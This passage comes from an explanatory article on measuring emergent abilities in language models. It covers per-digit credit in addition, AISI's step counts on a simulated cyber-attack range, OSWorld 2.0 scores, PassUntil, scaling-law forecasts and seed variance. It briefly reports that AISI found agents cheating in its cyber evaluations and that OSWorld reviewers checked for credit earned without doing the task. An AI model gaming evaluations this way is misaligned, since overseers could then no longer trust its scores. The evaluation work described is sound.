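Each part of the answer also needs its own chance level. When four random numbers below 1,000 are added, the sum falls between 1,000 and 1,999 about 46% of the time. A model that writes 1 as the thousands digit on every problem will be right about 46% of the time, while guessing the units digit succeeds 10% of the time. An accuracy of 46% is therefore no better than chance for the thousands digit but well above chance for the units digit.

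Finally, the tester has to fix each part's weight before seeing the results, because a tester who chose the weights afterwards could support either side of an argument about emergence. Suppose three models of increasing size score 90, 95 and 99% on an easy part and 0, 0 and 80% on a hard part. If the easy part carries 90% of the weight, the totals are 81, 86 and 97%, a fairly gradual rise. If the hard part carries 90%, they are 9, 10 and 82%, a jump at the largest model.

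### The order in which networks learn digits

It isn't always obvious which digits are easy for a network to learn. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, and tracked the error rate for each digit of the answer. Their main network had about 10 million parameters and trained on a million examples. People add from the units column upward because each column needs the carry from the one below. The network learned the digits in the opposite order, from the thousands down to the units.

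This order did not change when the network wrote its answers backwards, units digit first. The network learned more slowly overall with this format, and its error rates fell more abruptly, even though the format matches the human procedure and should have made learning easier.

Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical explanation. They prove that, for random inputs, the hundreds digit of any one of the four numbers carries information about the answer's thousands digit, because a large hundreds digit makes a large total more likely. They also prove that no single input digit carries information about any of the answer's other digits. For example, knowing one number's units digit doesn't help predict the answer's units digit, because the other three numbers make every result equally likely. However, once the carry out of a column is known, the input digits in that column become informative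 about the answer's digit there, so learning one digit can make the next one learnable.

They tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The error rates on most of the lower digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The random digits might have disrupted training, so they also ran a version with correct answers in which errors on the thousands digit did not affect training. The error rates on the lower digits again stayed at the level of guessing.

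The table below shows an idealized version of this order, in which the network masters each digit completely before making any progress on the next. The figures are calculated from the chance levels, not taken from experiments.

| Digits mastered | Average credit per digit | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 0.05% |
| Thousands | 33% | 0.1% |
| Thousands and hundreds | 55% | 1% |
| Thousands, hundreds and tens | 78% | 10% |
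| All four | 100% | 100% |

Exact match makes the final stage look like the only important one, whereas average credit rises by roughly similar amounts at every stage. But at each stage one digit goes from guessing to mastery, so a steady rise in the average can come from a series of abrupt changes in individual digits. The tester has to plot each digit separately to see them. In the actual experiments, the training loss dropped sharply at the same time as progress on particular digits.

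These changes happened during training, so they don't show that abilities jump between model sizes. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks of about 20 million and 100 million parameters, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia. All of them learned the higher digits first. Within that range, larger networks showed no sign of learning addition differently, although the order in which they learned the digits is only indirect evidence of the method they used.

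The two studies found broadly similar results for multiplication by a single digit. The networks of Zhao and colleagues learned the product's digits from both ends toward the middle, with the units digit among the first. The results for addition differed. Qiu and colleagues trained their one-layer network to add two five-digit numbers, and it learned the units digit fastest. The number of addends may explain the difference. With two numbers, the units digit depends on 100 possible pairs of digits, which a network could memorize. With four numbers, it depends on 10,000 combinations. Whatever the reason, a tester cannot assume that the same digits will be easy in every version of a task.

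Accuracy on one part of a task can fall while a network is learning. Zhao and colleagues trained another network to decide whether one four-digit number was greater than, less than or equal to another. It first learned to compare the thousands digits, then got worse on pairs that differed only in that digit, apparently because it had begun to answer "equal" when the other digits matched. It recovered later in training. A tester who measured only the low point would have concluded that the network was losing the skill.

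### Steps completed in a simulated network

For long tasks, evaluators often count completed steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how far an agent can get through a 32-step attack without help. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

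In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had completed an average of 16 steps over 10 runs. Anthropic's newer model, Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and was the first to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

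Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 7 to 65% for 3 out of 10, and 26 to 88% for 6 out of 10. If the two checkpoints had the same success rate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The difference between no completions for Opus 4.6 and three for Mythos Preview would occur about one time in five if the models were equally likely to finish. A single run moves the score by 10 points, which is the difference between the 2 of 10 that the news site The Decoder gave as AISI's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the 3 of 10 in AISI's May post.

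The step counts contain more information. Opus 4.6 earned half the available credit, but it would be wrong to treat this as a 50% chance of success on each step, because the average counts every step that a run never reached as a failure. Suppose instead that all steps are equally difficult, that an agent passes each one with probability p, and that a run ends at the first failure. Then:

average steps completed = p + p² + … + p³²

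chance of finishing = p³²

An average of 16 steps requires p = 0.953, which gives a 22% chance of finishing, while an average of 22 requires p = 0.976, which gives 46%. Under this model, the failure rate per step fell by about half, from 4.7% to 2.4%, and the chance of finishing roughly doubled. A moderate improvement on each step could therefore produce the first completed run without any new ability.

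The completion counts are lower than this model predicts, but compatible with it. The model predicts about two completions in ten attempts for Opus 4.6, which had none. If the true rate were 22%, ten failures in a row would occur about 9% of the time. For Mythos Preview, the model predicts between four and five completions, and three or fewer would occur about a quarter of the time.

The step data give some reason to doubt that the steps are equally difficult. Mythos Preview's ten runs completed about 220 steps, 96 of them in the three successful runs. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, while the model predicts 13 for unsuccessful runs. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it would also arise if the early steps were easier than the later ones.

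AISI's July comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, supports the same conclusion. Over ten runs, the average progress of GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with that of Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If every step were equally difficult, two models that progressed together for 11 steps should usually continue together, so some of the later steps probably require something that GLM-5.2 lacks. AISI cautions that these curves cannot show whether a stalled model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

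Unequal difficulty between steps matters because very different sets of runs can have the same average. On a 32-step task, the average would be 16 if every run stopped after step 16 and none finished, or if half the runs failed immediately and the other half finished. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to know how many runs reached each step and how many of those got past it. If a model suddenly began to pass a step where all earlier models had stopped, that would be much better evidence of a new ability than an increase in the average.

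The calculation also assumes that a run ends when the agent fails, but an agent can keep trying until it has used its 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined how progress on this range depended on the number of tokens. Three of the five models were still completing more steps at the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had leveled off, apparently because it could go no further, and the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had leveled off at a high average, but below 32. If a model is still improving at the limit, the number of steps it completes depends partly on the token budget.

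A model can also score low without being tested on the skill of interest. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, concerns the systems that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview did not complete the range because it got stuck in sections that involved ordinary office computing. AISI therefore noted that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was weak on industrial systems. The later checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

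An agent can also earn credit without doing the work as intended. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to read the records of the runs as well as count the steps.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of scale. Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 are separate releases rather than different sizes within one model family. The increase from 3 to 6 completions, if it was real, occurred between two checkpoints of the same model.

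### Sub-tests and completed tasks in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, gives partial credit on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several programs. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. After each run, the evaluator checks the final state of the files and websites against a list of checkpoints, with an average of 27 per task.

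The benchmark has two headline scores. The partial score is the average share of credit earned across all tasks, and the binary score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent earned full credit. In its best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on the binary measure and 54.8% on the partial one, so it earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it did not complete.

Predicting task completion from checkpoint pass rates fails badly here if the tester applies the method to the whole benchmark. If the agent passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 0.548, it would complete fewer than one task in ten million, but it completed one in five. Evidently, success on one checkpoint is correlated with success on others in the same task, and some tasks are far easier than others. A useful prediction would need checkpoint pass rates for each task, measured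 over repeated runs.

Models with nearly the same partial score can also differ in how often they complete tasks. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. None of the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length completed any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on those tasks remained high. A developer who followed only the partial score could expect models to complete tasks well before they can.

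XLANG Lab took some precautions against empty credit. Two people independently completed each task and checked that the checkpoints covered the main work and had balanced weights. Reviewers also looked for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked. For instance, if a task requires the shortest walking route but the evaluator checks only the places along the way, a driving route could pass.

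They also examined whether particular difficulties caused the failures, recording for each run whether the agent handled the difficulty, failed because of it, or never faced it. The last category includes agents that failed earlier for another reason and agents that found a shortcut. Unlike the AISI averages, these records can distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of opportunity.

Binary and partial scores are not comparable. Suppose a developer reports that a later model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 under partial scoring. That looks like a gain of 52 points over Opus 4.8's binary score of 20.6%, but the gain over Opus 4.8's partial score is only 18 points. The other 34 points come from the change in scoring rule, and a chart that mixed the two rules would show a jump even if the models had improved steadily.

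Two partial scores may not be comparable either. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves by exploring new environments, reports results on 82 of the 108 tasks and uses an August version of the benchmark, while the original results used the June version. It also counts one task as zero because a setup failure left it without a valid score. Comparing two models on this benchmark requires the same scoring rule, benchmark version, tasks and treatment of failed runs.

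## Measuring very low success rates and testing the shape of the curve

Sampling a model many times can also reveal progress that a pass-or-fail score misses. The tester still counts only fully correct answers, but can detect a success rate of one in ten thousand.

### When zero means too few attempts

If a model's success probability is p, the chance that it fails all n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so after n failures and no successes, 3/n is an upper 95% confidence bound on p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns that finding no adverse events in a trial does not show that a treatment causes none.

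Zero successes in 100 attempts are therefore compatible with any success rate up to about 3%, and zero in 100,000 with any rate up to 0.003%. By the same arithmetic, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

A thousand attempts at each of 100 questions tightly bound the model's success rate on those questions, but not on others of the same kind. Even if the model can solve none of the 100, it might solve up to 3% of the questions that the test could have included. The attempts must use random sampling, because a model that always picks its most probable next token will keep producing the same answer.

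### How PassUntil works

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that many small models appear to have no ability only because evaluators sample them too rarely. In a pilot experiment, they gave four small open models up to 10,000 attempts at each question in two BIG-Bench tasks. The models solved most of the questions at least once.

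Their method, PassUntil, works as follows for each question:

1. The model generates an answer, and the tester checks it before asking for another.
2. The tester stops after r correct answers and records the total number of attempts, K.
3. The estimated success probability is r/K.
4. If the model has not produced r correct answers by a fixed limit, the tester stops anyway. Hu and colleagues set the limit at 100,000 attempts for most tasks and 10,000 for programming problems.

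The tester then averages the estimates over all the questions. Hu and colleagues recommend an r of 1 or 2. With r = 2, a question the model solves 20% of the time takes about 10 attempts, while one it solves once in 10,000 attempts takes about 20,000, so most of the sampling goes to the hard questions.

The method has infinite resolution only in theory, because the limit on K, the number of attempts, restricts how low a success rate it can detect. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of recording no success. Estimates from a single question are also imprecise. If the first success comes on the thousandth attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 270. Averaging over many questions narrows this range.

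Averaging doesn't remove a bias in the estimate, however. Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed result most probable, but it is too high on average. If the true rate is 0.1% and r is 1, the estimates average 0.69%, because a lucky early success produces a very large estimate. With r = 2, they average about 0.2%. When r is at least 2, (r − 1)/(K − 1) gives an unbiased estimate. Hu and colleagues may not have used such small values of r throughout. The success rates they list for two programming problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests a fixed 1,600 attempts at each.

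*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests another way to reduce the number of attempts needed. The tester varies the number of attempts per question, then fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success rates across all questions. This uses the information in questions with no successes, but the accuracy of the estimate for the hardest questions depends on whether the true success rates follow a beta distribution.

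### Successes that come from guessing

PassUntil works only when guessing almost never succeeds. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing will soon pick the right one by chance. Hu and colleagues restrict the method to tasks where the random baseline is zero and leave multiple-choice tests to future work.

Guessing can affect written answers too. In the BIG-Bench task Emoji Movie, the model has to name a film from a plot told in emojis, and the scoring rule accepts any output that contains the title, so a model can easily name a film called *It* by accident. Hu and colleagues found that large and small models did about equally well on such titles, and removed 9 of their 50 questions for this reason. They also removed 3 of 50 questions from the Date Understanding task because the model could copy the answer from the question.

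This may not have been enough for Date Understanding. A model that wrote a date in the right format and year but chose the day at random would be right once in 365 attempts, or 0.27% of the time. The largest model Hu and colleagues trained scored 0.35%. Some of the improvement they measured at smaller sizes could therefore have come from learning to write a plausible date.

### From the loss curve to the task scaling law

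With measurable success rates for small models, a tester can ask what curve they should follow. Hu and colleagues derive one by extending the argument that an answer's success probability is the product of its token probabilities. They assume that the loss on token i of the correct answer falls with model size N as

loss on token i = c_i × N^(−a) + floor

where c_i and a are positive. The probability of each token is exp(−loss), so multiplying the probabilities adds the losses. If a good enough model could always answer correctly, the floor is zero. Writing c for the sum of all the c_i, and PU for the success rate that PassUntil estimates, gives the task scaling law:

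PU = exp(−c × N^(−a))

Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives −log PU = c × N^(−a). A second logarithm gives

log(−log PU) = log c − a × log N

A plot of log(−log PU) against log N should therefore be a straight line with slope −a. The line falls as models improve, because −log PU shrinks toward zero as the success rate approaches 1.

The derivation assumes that one way of writing the correct answer is much more probable than any other, and that the loss on every token falls at the same rate. Neither assumption is generally true. Programming problems, for example, have many correct solutions. The formula is best treated as a reference curve whose usefulness depends on how well it fits the data.

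### Three shapes of growth

Hu and colleagues classify tasks by the shape of this plot. If it is straight, the task follows the scaling law. If it is convex (the downward slope gets shallower), growth is slower than the law predicts. If it is concave (the slope gets steeper), they call the result accelerated emergence.

The invented success rates below illustrate the three shapes. All three start with the same two values.

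| Size (smallest = 1) | Slower than the law | Scaling law | Accelerated emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006% | 0.0006% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 0.012% | 0.012% | 0.012% |
| 16 | 0.075% | 0.12% | 0.45% |
| 64 | 0.22% | 0.63% | 8.8% |

In the middle column, −log PU falls by a quarter with each fourfold increase in size. All three columns show rapid growth, and a test of 100 attempts would probably find no successes until the last row. Only accelerated emergence counts as a departure from the trend, which here is the task scaling law.

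### Predicting a 2.4-billion-parameter model

To test the law, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, each with seven sizes from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained one series on computer code and the other on a mixture of code and text. They fitted the law to the six smaller models in each series and predicted the success rate of the largest.

Hu and colleagues made each prediction in two ways. The dataset-level fit draws one line through the success rates averaged over all the questions. The question-level fit gives every question its own curve and averages the predictions. The difference matters because questions improve at different rates. On one problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems graded by running the submitted code, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 80% between the smallest model and the 1.5-billion-parameter one. On another, it was zero for the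 three smallest models and reached only 0.8%. For questions with too few successes to fit a curve, they estimated the success rate from the loss on a reference answer.

| Task and series | Observed | Dataset-level prediction | Question-level prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixed | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
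| Emoji Movie, mixed | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first question-level prediction is off by only 0.05% of the observed value, a figure Hu and colleagues put in their abstract. This closeness is partly luck, because even 10,000 attempts at each of the 164 problems would leave a sampling error of roughly 0.2 or 0.3%. The other question-level errors are 2.9, 1.7 and 19%, and the simpler dataset-level fit did better on Emoji Movie.

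The predictions also cover only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much computation, a far smaller step than the one between the two largest GPT-3 models. Still, the experiment shows that a forecaster could predict success rates well below 1%, which an ordinary test would have recorded as zero.

### Tasks that accelerated

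Hu and colleagues then examined eight BIG-Bench tasks called unnatural in-context learning. Each prompt contains four examples of an odd rule, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and the model must apply the rule to a new case. They used 20 questions per task and allowed up to 100,000 attempts at each question.

On five of the eight tasks, the plot of log(−log PU) was concave. On the other three, the smallest one or two models never succeeded, so the curves lacked points at the end where a bend would be easiest to see. Hu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the 20 questions, but 20 is a small sample, and a single question that a model always answers correctly adds five percentage points to its average.

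They considered two explanations, the first being that these tasks require several steps. They prove that if the success rate on each step follows the scaling law, combining the steps slows growth or leaves it unchanged. The total −log PU is the sum of the values for the steps, so as the fast-improving steps approach perfection, the slowest one makes up most of the total. Suppose the values for one step are 8, 2 and 0.5 at three model sizes, and those for another are 2, 1.8 and 1.62. The total falls by 62% at the first increase in size and by 44% at the second. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the curve is always convex or straight.

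The second explanation is that a model contains several circuits, or groups of components, that can each solve the task. If each circuit follows the scaling law and the model does as well as its best circuit, the model's curve is concave or straight. Each circuit has its own straight line on the plot, and the model's curve follows whichever line is lowest. A steeper line eventually crosses below a shallower one, so the curve can only get steeper. For example, a memorizing circuit might have −log PU values of 6, 5 and 4.2, while a more general circuit has 20, 8 and 3.2. The model's values are then 6, 5 and 3.2, and its progress accelerates when the general circuit becomes the better one.

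A concave curve does not prove that such a change of method occurred, because guessing can produce the same shape. A constant rate of lucky answers appears on the plot as a horizontal line. If real ability follows the scaling law and eventually exceeds that rate, the combined curve will bend downward even though nothing accelerated. A crude habit, such as copying part of the prompt, could have the same effect. The first theorem also does not rule out acceleration on multi-step tasks, since the individual steps might depart from the scaling law.

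Hu and colleagues fitted a version of the two-circuit formula to the eight tasks and found that it matched the data better than a straight line. The formula has four adjustable numbers, compared with two for a line, so a better fit to seven points is weak evidence. They call their check of the hypothesis superficial, and acknowledge that they tested no models of 10 billion parameters or more and that they fitted the curves for the accelerating tasks after the fact rather than predicting them.

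### Stating the forecast in advance

A tester can check a claim that an ability appeared unpredictably by trying to predict a larger model's score from the results of smaller ones. Before scoring the larger model, the tester writes down the questions, the number of attempts, the formula, the models used for the fit, and the forecast with its interval. Suppose the forecast is 5%, with a 95% interval from 1.5% to 12%. A score of 8% would then fit the trend, even if every smaller model had scored zero on the usual test, while a score of 30% would depart from it.

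A forecast without an interval can always be judged nearly right or badly wrong. A tester who makes forecasts with 95% intervals for many tasks should expect about one in 20 results to fall outside their intervals by chance.

The width of the interval depends on how many model sizes the tester has. The table below assumes that points scatter randomly around a straight line by 0.1 on the log(−log PU) scale, that sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, and that the next model is one step larger. The last column gives the smallest bend that is statistically significant, measured as the distance between the middle of the curve and a straight line joining its ends.

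| Model sizes in the fit | 95% interval for a forecast of 5% | Smallest significant bend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 75% | cannot be tested |
| 4 | 0.3 to 22% | 14 times the scatter |
| 5 | 0.9 to 15% | 4.6 times the scatter |
| 7 | 1.5 to 12% | 2.7 times the scatter |
| 10 | 1.9 to 10% | 2.1 times the scatter |

With three or four model sizes, the tester can hardly reject any forecast or detect any realistic bend in the curve. Seven sizes are enough to find a large bend if the measurements are precise. More attempts per model can reduce the scatter from limited sampling, but not the scatter from differences between training runs.

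### How well forecasts have done

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier project by plotting performance against loss. Performance improved smoothly along the expected curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend, or rose in an S-shaped breakthrough. Only the breakthroughs resemble emergence as people usually describe it, so the remaining 61% is not an estimate of how many abilities emerge unpredictably.

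They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two projects, and three behaved differently between the two. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one project but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecast can therefore fail because of the experiment's design as well as the ability being tested.

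Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They trained 130 models at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters, and used a formula of the same form as the task scaling law, with training computation in place of model size. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scored zero. On 12 benchmarks, they predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used to fit the formula. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K.

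They also tried a more flexible formula that allows one bend, but it gave no overall advantage on these benchmarks. It predicted better on six and worse on six, and its average error was slightly higher, at 2.5 points.

However, Krajewski and colleagues excluded from the fit any model that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. They report that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of computation, which differs between tasks. Their results show that a forecaster can often predict how a score will keep rising once it has begun to rise. The usual question about emergence is when a flat score will start to rise, which is harder to predict. PassUntil can help on tasks where guessing fails, but neither method solves the problem for multiple-choice tests.

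Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how far ahead such forecasts can reach. They repeatedly sampled answers to 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, using Pythia models of eight sizes. They then used the models trained with less compute to predict the success rate of the one trained with the most. On GSM8K, single-attempt forecasts were reliable only if the largest model in the fit had used at least about a hundredth of the target model's training compute. Above that threshold, the error in −log(success rate) leveled off at around 10%. For a true success rate of 2%, an error of that size would give a forecast between about 1.4% and 3%.

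Their formula adds a floor to −log(success rate), a term that Hu and colleagues assume is zero. For single attempts at GSM8K, the fitted floor was about 2, which implies that no amount of computation could raise the success rate above 14%. The Apple models, which were trained on more mathematical text, scored far higher. The fitted floor evidently describes Pythia and its training data, so forecasters should not treat it as a limit on larger models' performance.

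Newer methods predict accuracy from more than the amount of computation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict the rest of a model's accuracy curve from its early training. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, 44% lower than a standard S-shaped formula's. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps. Measures specific to each task predicted accuracy better than general loss or computation did. Both papers forecast later stages of training, so they don't show that the same methods would predict a larger model's accuracy.

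Poor training of the small models can also make a forecast wrong. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 combinations per model size, they found no usable scaling law for loss, but with 256 they found an accurate one. Small models were more sensitive to these choices than large ones. If the small models are badly tuned, they will perform worse than they should, so the line fitted to their results will be too steep and the forecast for the larger model too high. This could hide a real acceleration.

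All of these studies tested their forecasts on results that already existed or that the same researchers produced. Krajewski and colleagues, for example, chose their formula partly because an early look at the data showed a nearly straight line. Holding back the largest models removes some of the freedom to choose a formula after seeing the data, but it is a weaker safeguard than publishing a forecast before anyone trains the target model.

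A forecast also applies only to models trained in the same way. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on ordinary web text, performance on code and mathematics stayed near chance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can change task scores substantially without changing the computation used for the original training. If only the larger model has had such training, a missed forecast is not evidence that scale caused the difference.

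## Repeated training runs: when a jump depends on the random seed

Two models trained in the same way can differ in what they learn because each run has its own seed, the number that fixes its random choices. Developers usually train one model at each size, so a scaling curve normally compares single runs. If success depends on the seed, the curve can jump by chance.

### One run at each size

Suppose that every training run ends up scoring either 5% or 90% on a task, and that larger models succeed more often.

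| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that score 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Mean score of all runs | 22% | 56% |
| Most common score | 5% | 90% |

The mean rises by 34 points, while the most common score rises by 85. The most common score jumps because the share of successful runs passes one half, and a rise from 49% to 51% would have caused the same jump.

A developer who trains one model of each size has a 48% chance of seeing a jump from 5% to 90%, a 44% chance of seeing no change, and an 8% chance of seeing a fall from 90% to 5%. Even if half the runs succeeded at each size, so that size made no difference, the developer would have a 25% chance of seeing a jump.

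A few more training runs don't settle whether larger models succeed more often. If 2 of 10 smaller models and 6 of 10 larger ones succeeded, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. With 4 of 20 and 12 of 20, the probability falls to about one in 44.

### Hundreds of runs on addition and counting

To measure this effect, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from scratch with 200 seeds per size on an addition task and 250 on a counting task. Both tasks test whether a skill transfers to problems longer than those in training. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and has to write out every number from the first to the second. The counting models trained on sequences of length up to 30 and were tested at length 60. The addition models trained on lengths up to 35 and were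 tested at length 40. They wrote their answers backwards and received hints that marked the position of each digit.

The experiments varied the networks' depth (the number of layers) separately from their width (the number of attention heads in each layer). Attention heads combine information from different positions in the text.

For each seed, they drew a scaling curve and rated its abruptness with the emergence score from BIG-Bench. On the counting task, seed 93 produced a sharp breakthrough and seed 205 a nearly straight line, although the data and settings were the same. These were the most extreme curves among 250 seeds. Using the same seed at every size does not control for this variation, because a small network's starting weights have no meaningful relation to those of a larger one.

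The distributions of scores across seeds are better evidence. At many sizes, exact-match accuracy on addition fell into a low cluster and a high one. A curve drawn from one run per size jumps when one run comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one, and looks smooth when both come from the same cluster.

As in the invented example, the most common accuracy on addition rose sharply at a certain width or depth, while the mean rose more gradually. Zhao, Qin and colleagues then counted every run with more than 20% accuracy as a success. The share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually with size, except between two and three layers.

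On the counting task, making four-layer networks wider first lowered mean accuracy and then raised it. The mean fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs (those above 50% accuracy) kept improving throughout. A developer with one run per size could easily have concluded that the wider networks had lost the ability to count.

### Two clusters under a continuous measure

Exact match might have created the clusters by turning small differences between runs into large ones. Zhao, Qin and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure. For each test sequence, they took the highest loss on any token, then averaged these values across sequences. They supplied the correct preceding tokens at every position, so an early mistake could not affect later predictions.

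They chose the highest loss on any single token because an average can hide a failure. Suppose 39 tokens of a 40-token answer each have a loss of 0.01 and the other has a loss of 4. The average is only 0.11, but the model gives that one correct token a probability of about 2%, so it will almost certainly get the answer wrong.

On addition, the two clusters remained. On counting, the failed runs were more spread out, but they still formed a visible group in the two-layer networks, a quarter of which failed. An all-or-nothing threshold therefore cannot fully explain the clusters. The measure is still severe, since a single weak token determines the score of a whole sequence.

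### The minimum capacity for a skill

One-layer networks counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but none succeeded at length 60, however wide they were. On addition, highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the depth reached three layers or the width reached two heads. The runs did not all improve a little first and then slowly separate.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues interpret this point as the minimum capacity, the smallest network that can learn the task. To track the change, they calculated how far the scores at each size would have to shift to match those of the largest networks. This distance fell sharply at the minimum capacity and then changed gradually. Most runs succeeded only once the networks were larger than this minimum.

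A developer with one run per size would probably notice only the larger size and report it as the point where the ability becomes possible. Networks just below the apparent lower threshold might also succeed occasionally, because by the rule of three, no successes in 200 runs is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%.

### Relearning multiple choice in Qwen2.5

Training a large language model dozens of times costs too much for most researchers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues approximated repeated runs with Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. They replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training the whole model on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times per mixture with the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

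When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored close to zero because they could not handle the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around the guessing level or better. The two clusters at 10% differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer with one of the options, so the split is little evidence of how much they knew about the subjects.

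The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test to check whether they could be due to chance. The test uses a curve showing, for every score, the share of runs at or below it. If the scores have a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, while two clusters make it steep, then flat, then steep again. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could produce. The p-value is the chance of a dip at least that large in a same-sized sample from a flat distribution, which counts as having one peak. For the 10% mixture, the p-value was below 0.001.

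If both clusters are tight, the dip is about half the smaller cluster's share of the runs. An even split of 80 runs gives a dip of about 0.25, far more than chance would produce. If only 4 of the 80 runs succeeded, the dip would be about 0.025, which chance could easily produce. The dip test can therefore miss rare successes, which are what a tester would look for in models below a supposed threshold.

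The distribution of losses on the training text across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak. Other studies also find little variation in this kind of loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model was about 0.008. So two runs can have almost the same overall loss even if only one has learned a particular skill.

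With 10% MMLU data, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model consistently scored around the guessing level or better. This fits with larger models succeeding more reliably, but the comparison doesn't isolate size, because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice. The larger model also had only 20 runs per mixture, according to the paper's appendix. Even if none of 20 runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

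### Two rules for forming a question

A third experiment was about English grammar. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves the main auxiliary verb to the front to get "Will the dog that can swim bark?" This rule is called hierarchical because it depends on the structure of the sentence. A simpler, linear rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

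Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial English in which every example of question formation fitted both rules. The training data also contained statements for the model to copy, some with clauses nested in the middle, which encourage the hierarchical rule. The test used only sentences for which the two rules give different questions, so a model scores 100% if it always applies the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always applies the linear one.

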